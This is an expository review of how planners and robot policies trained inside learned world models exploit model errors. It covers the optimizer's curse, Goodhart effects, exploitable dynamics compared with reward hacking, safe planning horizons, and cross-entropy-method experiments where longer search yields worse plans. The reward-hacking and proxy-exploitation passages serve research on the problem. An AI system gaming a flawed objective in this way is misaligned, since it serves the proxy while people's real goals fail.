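Jiang and colleagues trained vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their simulator was a video generator with about 5 billion parameters that produced the next frames in response to the policy's actions. A small separate network then classified the frames as success or failure. An error in either network could give the policy credit for a task it hadn't completed.

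The physics simulator LIBERO served as the real environment. The researchers trained the video model on 1,500 runs of the original policy and then improved the policy inside it. The policy's success rate kept rising in the video model but lagged behind in LIBERO. After the researchers updated the video model with 1,000 runs of the improved policy, the two success rates agreed more closely. The paper plots the gap but doesn't report its size.

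A further comparison supports the idea that the policy had drifted away from the model's data. The table gives average success over two groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Runs used to train the video model | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

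An extra 1,000 runs from the original policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. The video model mainly lacked examples of the improved policy's behaviour.

Much of the simulated progress transferred. Even without the update, success rose by more than 25 points. With the full method, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one type of physical robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one, with 30 trials per task.

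In the same paper, training a policy in the video model of WMPO, an earlier method, left its success rate on LIBERO's long tasks at 13.8%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model was too unreliable for long tasks, but training in LIBERO itself, with the same number of runs, reached only 14.6%. The original policy may have succeeded too rarely to provide much to learn from.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how unreliable each generated clip was, and reduced the reward for simulated successes in clips with high estimates. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for their version of WoVR, which didn't update the video model. This suggests that some simulated successes had trained the policy incorrectly.

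The evidence is modest, though, because the method did worse than WoVR on one of the three groups, and Chen and colleagues chose the size of the reduction for each group after comparing results on those same groups.

In *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), training in a learned simulator raised average success on eight simulated tasks for robots with dexterous hands from 65.5% to 67.75%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. Success fell on two of the tasks, from 73.3% to 69.3% for hammering a nail and from 64.7% to 62.7% for folding glasses.

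Liu and colleagues suspect that the tasks interfered with one another, because a single policy had to learn all eight. The policy may also have exploited the model's errors, but the success rates alone aren't enough to tell whether it did. The researchers had already kept the simulated runs short, which may prevent some exploitation by giving errors less time to grow. Tracking simulated and real success for each task during training, as Jiang and colleagues did for their policy, would help separate the two explanations. If exploitation was the cause, simulated success at hammering should have risen while real success fell.

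## Why stronger search selects more model error

A planner can search harder by comparing more plans or by looking further ahead. Its world model stays the same, but the model's errors have more chances to determine which plan it chooses. The harm depends on whether the errors affect all plans alike or mainly make bad plans look good.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares N plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. For each plan,

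predicted value = true value + error,

where the error averages zero and doesn't depend on the true value. For a plan picked at random, the prediction is right on average. But a plan is more likely to win if its error happens to be positive, so the winner's prediction is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased.

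To see how large the effect is, let the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. The variances add up, so the predictions have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the winner's average prediction.
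3. True value and error have the same distribution and contribute to the prediction in the same way. On average, each therefore makes up half of it.

| Plans compared | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for other mixtures. The winner's average overstatement is

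(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where h² is the share of the variance in predictions that comes from true differences, σ is the standard deviation of the predictions, and κ is the average maximum from step 2. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 2, h² falls to 1/5 and σ rises to 2.24. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's prediction then averages 7.25 and its true value only 1.45. The less accurate model gives a higher forecast and a worse plan.

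The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is clearly best. In an example with three options and estimation errors of standard deviation 1, the average disappointment is 0.85 if all three are equally good. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart, because the best option is then chosen 98% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

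A planner that accepts the first good-enough plan has the same problem. Suppose every plan has a true value of −1, the errors again have a standard deviation of 1, and the planner accepts any plan with a predicted value above 0. About 16% of plans qualify. Their errors average 1.53, so the planner predicts a gain of 0.53 on average and gets a loss of 1.

#### Disappointment without decline

In the table, the winner's true value rises from 1.09 to 2.29 as the search grows, so the plan keeps getting better even as the forecast becomes less accurate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing treatments after randomized experiments, separates the quality of the choice from the accuracy of the forecast. Someone who only wants the best outcome can do well by choosing on the raw estimates. The overstatement matters to someone who relies on the forecast, for example to decide whether the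 plan is worth carrying out.

In this example, halving every prediction corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because the predictions stay in the same order. If some predictions are less reliable than others, the correction can change the winner. Suppose plan A has a predicted value of 4 and an error with standard deviation 1, while plan B has a predicted value of 5 and an error with standard deviation 3. True values still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected true value is 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2 for plan A and 5 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.5 for plan B. A planner that doesn't correct the predictions picks B. Planners that use learned dynamics models often face this choice, since the models' errors tend to be larger far from the training data.

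*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the optimizer's curse as one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The paper calls this form the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics corrects for it, but adds that the calculation is often infeasible.

### When more search makes the plan worse

A variant of the first example adds a rare, serious error. One plan in 1,000 has a predicted value of 10 and a true value of −5, and the rest are as before. An ordinary plan almost never has a predicted value that high, so the planner picks a flawed plan whenever its candidates include one. The chance that N candidates include a flawed plan is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

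| Plans compared | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | −2.32 |

The average true value peaks at about 1.3 with roughly 40 candidates and then falls. With 10,000 candidates, the planner is almost certain to pick a flawed plan. The predicted value rises throughout, so someone who sees only the predictions would conclude that more search helps. Experimenters have measured similar declines in working planners.

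With 100 candidates, about nine in ten searches still return ordinary plans, whose true value averages 1.77, so a few trials could easily miss the flaw.

#### Errors that favour bad plans

In this example, the error depends on the true value, because the plans with an error of +15 are also the worst ones. If the error didn't depend on the true value, selection couldn't do worse on average than picking a plan at random, because for any given error, a plan with a higher true value has a higher prediction and is more likely to be selected.

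Independent errors can still cause a milder decline if very large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between predicted and true value among the options with the highest predictions. With normally distributed errors, this correlation falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. If extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, as under some power laws, the correlation can become negative, and stricter selection then lowers the true value. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive.

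They also constructed a case in which errors average zero for every true value, but extreme errors are most common among the worst options. Stronger selection can then make the expected true value fall without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proposes that a similar link between error and true value explains a puzzle about reward models, which score the outputs of language models. Earlier experiments had found a decline in true value, even though the reward models' errors didn't appear extreme enough to cause one if they were independent of true value.

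The errors needn't be random. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with its level, peaks just before the maximum level and then drops to zero. If the peak benefit is 100, at 99% of the maximum level, a straight line through zero fitted to exact data at all levels predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum, where the real benefit is 0. The line's root-mean-square error over all levels is only about 6, but an optimizer using the line picks the maximum level, where the error is largest.

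#### Missing constraints

A missing constraint in a planning domain produces errors linked to plans' true value. In the flawed ball domain, the model is wrong only about plans that break the one-hand limit, and it always overrates them.

An optimal planner must in effect compare every plan in the domain, so it can't miss a better shortcut by chance, as a planner that samples only 10 random plans might.

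The faulty plans also aren't necessarily rare. In the maze with a hole in its wall, random sampling found the false three-step route far more often than the real seven-step one. More search may then help at first for a different reason, because a small sample would probably contain neither route. A quantilizer can limit the damage by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of always taking the top one.

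### Two models that rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by the order of policies, without assuming any distribution of errors. Let J(π) be the return of policy π under the real dynamics and J′(π) its return under the world model. The two sets of dynamics are exploitable if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

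Suppose a delivery robot starts half its runs in the kitchen and half in the hall, and can always take either a lift or a ramp. The ramp works 50% of the time from either place. The lift works 90% of the time from the kitchen and 70% from the hall, but the robot's world model swaps these two figures.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Lift from the kitchen, ramp from the hall | 70% | 60% |
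| Ramp from the kitchen, lift from the hall | 60% | 70% |
| Lift from both | 80% | 80% |
| Ramp from both | 50% | 50% |

The first two policies rank in opposite orders in the model and in reality, so the model is exploitable. But a planner that considers all four policies chooses the lift from both places, which is also the best policy in reality.

#### The theorem

The paper's main theorem is about policies that choose each action with some probability. It applies to any set that contains one such policy and all those with only slightly different probabilities. On such a set, a wrong model is exploitable unless the policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality, or all have the same return in the model or in reality.

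The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose the delivery robot takes the lift half the time from each place. If it takes the lift 10 percentage points more often from the kitchen and 10 points less often from the hall, its real success rate rises by 1 point and its predicted rate falls by 1. The model therefore ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. A change like this exists whenever the real and predicted returns increase fastest in different directions. The paper proves that if those directions agree everywhere, the model ranks all policies correctly.

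Limiting the search to good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small. It also covers policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic.

The theorem gives little information about how much a planner loses. The two policies whose order is reversed may differ by a millionth of a point, or the planner may reject both, as in the delivery example. The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimizer will choose the worse policy in the pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls its definition restrictive and notes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

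#### Comparison with reward hacking

The definition follows one that *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave for reward functions. The paper calls a true reward and a substitute hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same dynamics. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both other rooms, though its true reward is lower. No such reversal is possible if the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom.

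Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, but their proof relies on the return being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles the return. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because they multiply over time. If a robot stays upright with probability p at each step, it stays upright for three steps with probability p³. The 2026 paper therefore uses a more general argument that proves both theorems.

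The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies, as when a planner chooses from a fixed list. For rewards, an imperfect but unhackable substitute always exists in this case, given a minor condition that the 2026 paper adds to the original theorem. No such guarantee holds for dynamics. The paper's counterexample has three policies, including one that always earns the maximum reward and one that always earns nothing. Every possible model ranks the three correctly, so no model gives the imperfect ranking that the guarantee would require. Exploitation can't occur in this example, so it isn't evidence that finite sets are dangerous.

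Both definitions are stricter than the everyday idea of exploitation because they are symmetric, counting a model that underrates an excellent policy as well as one that overrates a terrible policy. The box-pushing example showed why an optimizer treats these two errors differently. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, even if its reward would undervalue that.

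*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that requiring unhackability is too restrictive and that a definition should set a threshold for true reward. Under a similar definition for world models, a planner would count as exploiting its model only when the chosen policy's real return falls below some baseline, such as its return before training. This definition would exclude the delivery robot, whose chosen policy is the best available.

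### How far ahead a planner can safely look

The 2026 paper also defines a weaker condition that ignores small reversals. A model is ε-exploitable if two policies rank in opposite orders in the model and the real environment, and their returns differ by more than ε in both. The paper then shows how far ahead a planner can look without risking such a reversal.

It measures distance ahead by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps. Later rewards still count, but all the weights together add up to 10. It measures model error by δ, the largest total variation distance between real and predicted outcomes for any state and action. This is the most that the model's probability for any set of next states can differ from the real one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective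 horizon is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a tolerance of ε = 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing the model error δ a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101.

To see where the 11 comes from, imagine a walking robot that earns 1 per step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. It has two gaits. One never fails, and the other has a 1% chance of causing a fall at each step, but the model has them the wrong way round. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait earns 11 and the risky one earns

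11 / (1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10.

The robot loses exactly 1 by following the model. At any longer horizon it would lose more, so the formula can't guarantee a longer safe horizon for every model with this much error.

The proof first shows that the predicted and real returns of any policy differ by at most some amount B. In a reversal larger than ε, the model must overestimate one policy's return and underestimate the other's, by more than 2ε in total. This is impossible if B is at most ε.

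A fixed tolerance for loss becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the maximum return grows too. A loss of 1 is 9% of the maximum return at 11 steps but 1% at 101 steps. If the user instead tolerates a loss of 10% of the maximum return, the same bound gives a horizon of about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 steps for an error of 0.0001.

#### Limits of the formula

The formula is for finite sets of states and actions, but a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Total variation distance can be a poor measure of error there. If the model predicts one exact position and the robot ends up a millimetre away, the distance is 1, the same as if it had ended up in another room.

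Because δ is the worst error anywhere, one bad prediction determines the result even if no sensible policy would come close to the situation where it applies. A missing delete effect makes the model certain of a state that can't occur, so δ = 1. The formula then gives a horizon of 1 + ε, or two steps with a tolerance of 1, however accurate the rest of the model is. Tests on recorded data also can't establish δ, because the data may not include the worst case.

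Actual reversals may be much smaller than the bound. The paper compares reversals with their bounds for four pairs of dynamics with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In the two exploitable pairs, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The other two pairs had no reversals, but their bounds were 7.83 and 5.58. The formula can show that a horizon is safe, but a longer horizon isn't necessarily dangerous.

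*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) presents a method that learns how much error accumulates around each state, instead of using a single worst-case figure. The planner then looks further ahead where the model is more accurate. In the paper's experiments, this made policy learning more efficient.

### Scarce data call for shorter horizons

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner with little data may do better by looking less far ahead than its task requires. They varied the discount factor used for planning and kept the one used to measure success fixed.

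They explain the benefit of a shorter horizon as a way to avoid overfitting, where a flexible model fits chance patterns in a small data set. The planning horizon controls how many policies could be optimal under some possible dynamics. If the planner considers only the immediate reward, and no state has a tie for the best action, only one policy can be optimal. As the horizon grows, the number never falls, and it eventually reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2) for |A| actions and |S| states, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. With a longer horizon, errors in the estimated dynamics can therefore make more policies look optimal, much like a larger N in the optimizer's curse.

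For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss from planning with estimated dynamics is

(hₑ − h) + 2h² √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/p) / 2n).

Here h is the planning horizon, hₑ is the horizon over which success is measured, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at h. The model uses n samples of each action in each state, and the bound holds with probability 1 − p. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, so it shrinks as h grows. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with h and shrinks with more data.

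The bound explains why the best horizon should grow with the amount of data, but it is too loose for choosing one. With 10 states, two actions, 50 samples of each action in each state, hₑ = 100 and p = 0.05, the bound stays above 99 at every planning horizon, and no policy can lose more than 100 anyway.

#### Experiments with random problems

Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and two actions. For each problem, they built models from 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs, and compared planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They always scored the resulting plans with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 100 steps.

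The best planning discount factor averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, an effective horizon of only about two or three steps, and rose with the amount of data. The problems probably favoured short horizons, because each action led to one of five random states and so had little influence on the distant future. In a maze where the only reward may be many steps away, a planner that looks three steps ahead might never find it.

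They found a similar pattern with UCT, a planner that samples simulated runs and concentrates on promising actions. The simulator was accurate, but the planner could sample only a limited number of runs, so its estimates contained random error. On RockSample, a standard test problem, the planner earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, whether it sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs. The best depth increased with the number of runs. A planner can therefore favour actions because of errors from the search itself, even when the simulator is accurate.

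An engineer doesn't know the best horizon in advance but can estimate it by cross-validation. The engineer builds one model from part of the data, plans in it with several discount factors, and evaluates the resulting policies in a second model built from the rest. In the random problems, this method came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size. It could still fail if both parts of the data had the same gap, such as the missing strong pushes in the box example.

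A planner with a shorter horizon also misses later consequences. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that reliable short-term predictions don't establish long-term safety, because a decision can have effects beyond the period the model predicts well. In the cave-diving domain, a planner that looked ahead only as far as the photograph could send the diver in without enough oxygen to return, even if its model of every action were correct.

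## Experiments in which longer planning gave worse plans

In the example with one flawed plan in 1,000, a longer search eventually led to a worse plan, although the predicted value kept rising. Researchers can test for this in a real planner by stopping its search at different points and executing the plan it has at each point. Most such tests use the cross-entropy method, a common way to search with learned world models.

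"Longer" here means more time spent searching, not more steps in the plan. Planning too few steps ahead causes a different failure. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the imagined trajectory, even if the model predicts perfectly.

### The cross-entropy method

The world models in these experiments predict compressed lists of numbers instead of images. The user supplies a picture of the goal. A plan's predicted cost is the squared distance between the list the model predicts for the end of the plan and the list for the goal picture, so lower is better.

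*LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents one of these models, LeWM, explains the cross-entropy method (CEM). With the settings of the main study below, it works like this:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a normal distribution, which has a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence.
2. Use the world model to calculate the predicted cost of each sequence.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
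4. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the 30 kept sequences.
5. Repeat from step 1 until 30 rounds are complete, then return the mean as the plan.

The planner compares 9,000 sequences in all. Each round samples near the actions that did well in the previous one, but CEM may still miss the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

The box-pushing example shows how an extra round can spoil a plan. The model predicts 10 cm of sliding per unit of force, while the real box tips over at any force above 5. Suppose CEM starts with a mean force of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the best tenth of the pushes each time. Ignoring chance variation in the samples, the first rounds go as follows:

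| Round | Mean force | Predicted distance | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 47.5 cm | 47.5 cm |
| 2 | 5.48 | 54.8 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 | 5.77 | 57.7 cm | 0 cm |

A planner that stopped after one round would have a good plan. The second round pushes the mean past the tipping point, and later rounds only raise the predicted distance. The mean levels off just below 6 because the spread shrinks with each round.

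### Boney's 2019 experiments

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, called planning "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They trained a network on recordings of a simulated chemical reactor under ordinary control, then used gradient search to plan an increase in production from 100 to 130 kmol an hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, and when they applied it, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kPa.

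The researchers thought a more efficient optimizer would be more likely to exploit the model's errors. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, gradient search exploited the model much more than CEM did. On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole and there are fewer actions to choose, neither method noticeably exploited it.

To fix this, the researchers trained a second network to remove noise from recorded trajectories. It changes familiar trajectories little and unfamiliar ones a lot, so the planner can subtract the size of the change from the predicted return as a penalty. On Half-cheetah, this raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, although returns varied by about 3,000 either way. Gradient search failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it.

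In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, a preprint from November 2026, Tian, Wen and Li set out to measure how often the real return falls during the search while the predicted return stays high. This happened in one of their examples. All their experiments are in simulation.

### Success after each round of search

An adversarial example is an input optimized until a classifier is confidently wrong about it. Tian and colleagues produced a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labelled a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. They suspected that CEM does something similar when it optimizes actions against a world model.

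The researchers tested published models without retraining them. The planner used the DINO-WM model on Wall, where a small agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. It used LeWM on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and on TwoRoom, another task with a door. Wall had 148 problems, and the other two tasks had 200 each. After every round, they executed CEM's current plan from the same starting point, without replanning.

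| Task | Success at the best round | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds. After that, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, measured on the image the simulator reached, began to rise. Over the first 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks.

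The declines on Cube and TwoRoom are small. More search didn't always lower the success rate. With 900 sequences per round instead of 300, for 30 rounds, the success rate rose slightly on Wall, from the original 0.39 to 0.45, and fell slightly on Cube, from the original 0.64 to 0.59.

#### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems it loses after solving them:

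adversarial rate = problems the final plan fails / all problems solved after at least one round,

where the numerator counts only problems that an earlier plan solved. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, and its final plan failed 64 of those, a rate of 52%.

They also tested a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI, which averages sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. The task in PushT is to push a T-shaped block into place, in PointMaze to get through a maze, and in Reacher to move an arm by setting the forces at its joints.

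| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems later lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
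| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the thirteen combinations lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. A long search therefore doesn't always lead to bad plans, even with the same planner and a similar kind of model.

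The adversarial rate can make the decline look larger than it is, because it counts problems that the planner stops solving but not those it starts solving. If a plan only just succeeds or fails, small changes between rounds can turn success into failure and back. On Cube, CEM's adversarial rate was 16%, although its success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. Still, Tian and colleagues could compare the failing final plan with the earlier successful one for 61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube, and in every case the model gave the failing plan the lower cost, so the planner chose it.

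### The labelling error behind the Wall results

The highest rates came from Wall, and Tian and colleagues traced CEM's failures there to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded camera images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action causes. CEM then found plans with actions that were too large.

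The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same mistake. To confirm the cause, the researchers trained the model further on corrected positions. CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and its success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Further training on the uncorrected positions raised success only to 0.42 in a test on 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction.

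The researchers could correct the data without access to the simulator. When they read the positions from the images instead, success reached 0.85 and the adversarial rate fell to 3%.

Four of the seven high rates in the table are from Wall. The paper reports results with corrected positions only for DINO-WM with CEM, so it is unclear how much of the problem with JEPA-WM came from the same mistake. The paper doesn't trace the failures on Cube or Reacher to a particular error.

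A simpler remedy is to limit every sampled action to the range found in the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate only from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside that range to begin with, and the rate stayed at 16%. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions in ways that the model predicted wrongly.

### Why the model's own predictions give little warning

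Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could identify a failing plan before execution. For problems CEM had already solved at an earlier round, they measured how well each score separated later plans that still worked from those that didn't. A result of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
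| Distance of the predicted end from the nearest training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other measures of unfamiliarity | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the recorded range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the model's prediction, and CEM has already selected plans whose predicted end state looks like the goal. On Wall, the predicted end state shows the agent in the correct room whether or not the plan works. The training data contain many such states, so a failed plan's prediction is unusual only in that the planned actions wouldn't lead to it.

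The predicted cost did help earlier in the search. At certain rounds on Wall, the researchers executed 50 of CEM's candidate sequences and compared their predicted and true costs. If one candidate's predicted cost was 1 lower than another's, its true cost was on average 0.85 lower at round 10 but only 0.44 lower at round 20. The rest of the predicted difference was model error.

This share plays the same role as h² in the formula for the optimizer's curse. It probably falls because the candidates become more alike each round, which reduces the real differences between them while the model's errors remain. An average of 44% doesn't fully explain why the plans got worse, because the candidate with the lower predicted cost would still tend to be better. The share may have been negative on the problems CEM went on to lose, but the paper gives only the average.

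### Reading the actions back from the prediction

A planner can treat a mismatch between its planned actions and the movement its model predicts as a warning. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) train an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action taken between two consecutive states. They apply it to the predicted states and add the difference between the inferred and planned actions to the planning cost. They report improvements with four world models on six tasks.

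Tian and colleagues adapted this idea to models that predict only one state for every five actions. Two consecutive states aren't enough to determine the individual actions between them, because an agent that moves right by 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 units ends in the same place as one that moves by 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. On TwoRoom, a network could infer the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but its guesses at the individual actions were no better than always guessing their average.

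Their round-trip check therefore compares only the sums. For each block of five actions, it squares the difference between the planned sum and the sum inferred from the predicted states, then averages over the blocks to get r. CEM then minimizes

predicted cost + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r,

where σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and of r across the current candidates. The ratio puts the two on the same scale, and β sets how much the check counts. The researchers chose β for each task using about 50 separate problems.

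Suppose a block's planned actions add up to 12, but its predicted states look like a movement whose actions add up to 5. The block then contributes (12 − 5)² = 49 to the average. A plan whose actions match its predicted movement gets almost no penalty, so the planner can choose it despite a higher predicted cost.

#### Gains from the check

Tian and colleagues also ran a version in the style of ACID, which compares individual actions, using the same network and data. These are the success rates after 30 rounds without replanning:

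| Planning method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With individual actions checked | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| With sums checked | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The round-trip check also lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. Stopping CEM early gave success rates of 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube, better than letting it finish but worse than using the check. The largest gain for MPPI was on Wall with JEPA-WM, where success rose from 0.56 to 0.94.

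On Wall, the researchers compared the check with an ensemble, which penalizes plans when several versions of the model make different predictions. The success rate was 0.76 with the check and 0.61 with an ensemble of five versions. If all five learned from the same faulty positions, they could make the same wrong prediction, which would explain why the penalty helped less.

Even with the check, more search could still make plans worse. On Wall, success fell from 0.76 after 30 rounds to 0.65 after 60. The check also relies on actions adding up, as they do when an agent moves across a room. On Reacher, where forces at the joints have more complicated effects, it raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41.

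The check did not significantly improve success for the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and five of the six had lower success with it. Success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 for JEPA-WM on PushT and from 1.00 to 0.92 for DINO-WM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and not adding the check to planners with a low rate. Measuring the rate requires a simulator or some other way to execute many plans from the same starting point.

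### What replanning hides

Researchers usually report success with replanning, which lets the planner recover from a bad plan. With replanning on Wall, CEM solved 88% of the problems alone and 89% with the check. But its first plan solved only 54% alone, compared with 66% with the check. The published settings for replanning on Wall also stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins.

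Replanning didn't remove the difference on Cube, where success was 0.70 without the check and 0.81 with it.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found a similar effect of replanning with JEPA-WM on PointMaze. With replanning, a small search succeeded in 89.6% of runs and a large one in 91.0%. When the planner had to follow its first plan to the end, the figures were 61.8% and 77.1%. The results with replanning therefore hide most of the difference in quality between the two searches' plans.

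### Independent results

Zhang and Li's results are also evidence against a general rule that more search gives worse plans. They compared a small CEM search (5 rounds of 64 sequences) with a large one (30 rounds of 300). The larger search raised the single-plan success rate from 12.5% to 67.4% with JEPA-WM on PushT, and from 16.0% to 64.6% with DINO-WM on Wall, the task where Tian and colleagues found a steep decline.

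Because Zhang and Li tested only two sizes of search, success could have peaked between them. But their final 64.6% on Wall is much higher than the 39% Tian and colleagues found. They used a version of DINO-WM trained for a different release and kept only the 10 best sequences each round, so the size of the decline on Wall may depend on details like these. For JEPA-WM on Wall, the two studies found similar final success rates for CEM, 73.6% and 71%.

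Zhang and Li also executed every candidate from the last round of each search. After the small search on Wall with DINO-WM, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 22.9% of runs, compared with 2.8% for a random candidate. After the large search, the figures were 64.6% and 62.6%. This fits the finding that predicted differences mean less late in the search, since the model's predictions barely helped in choosing among the remaining candidates.

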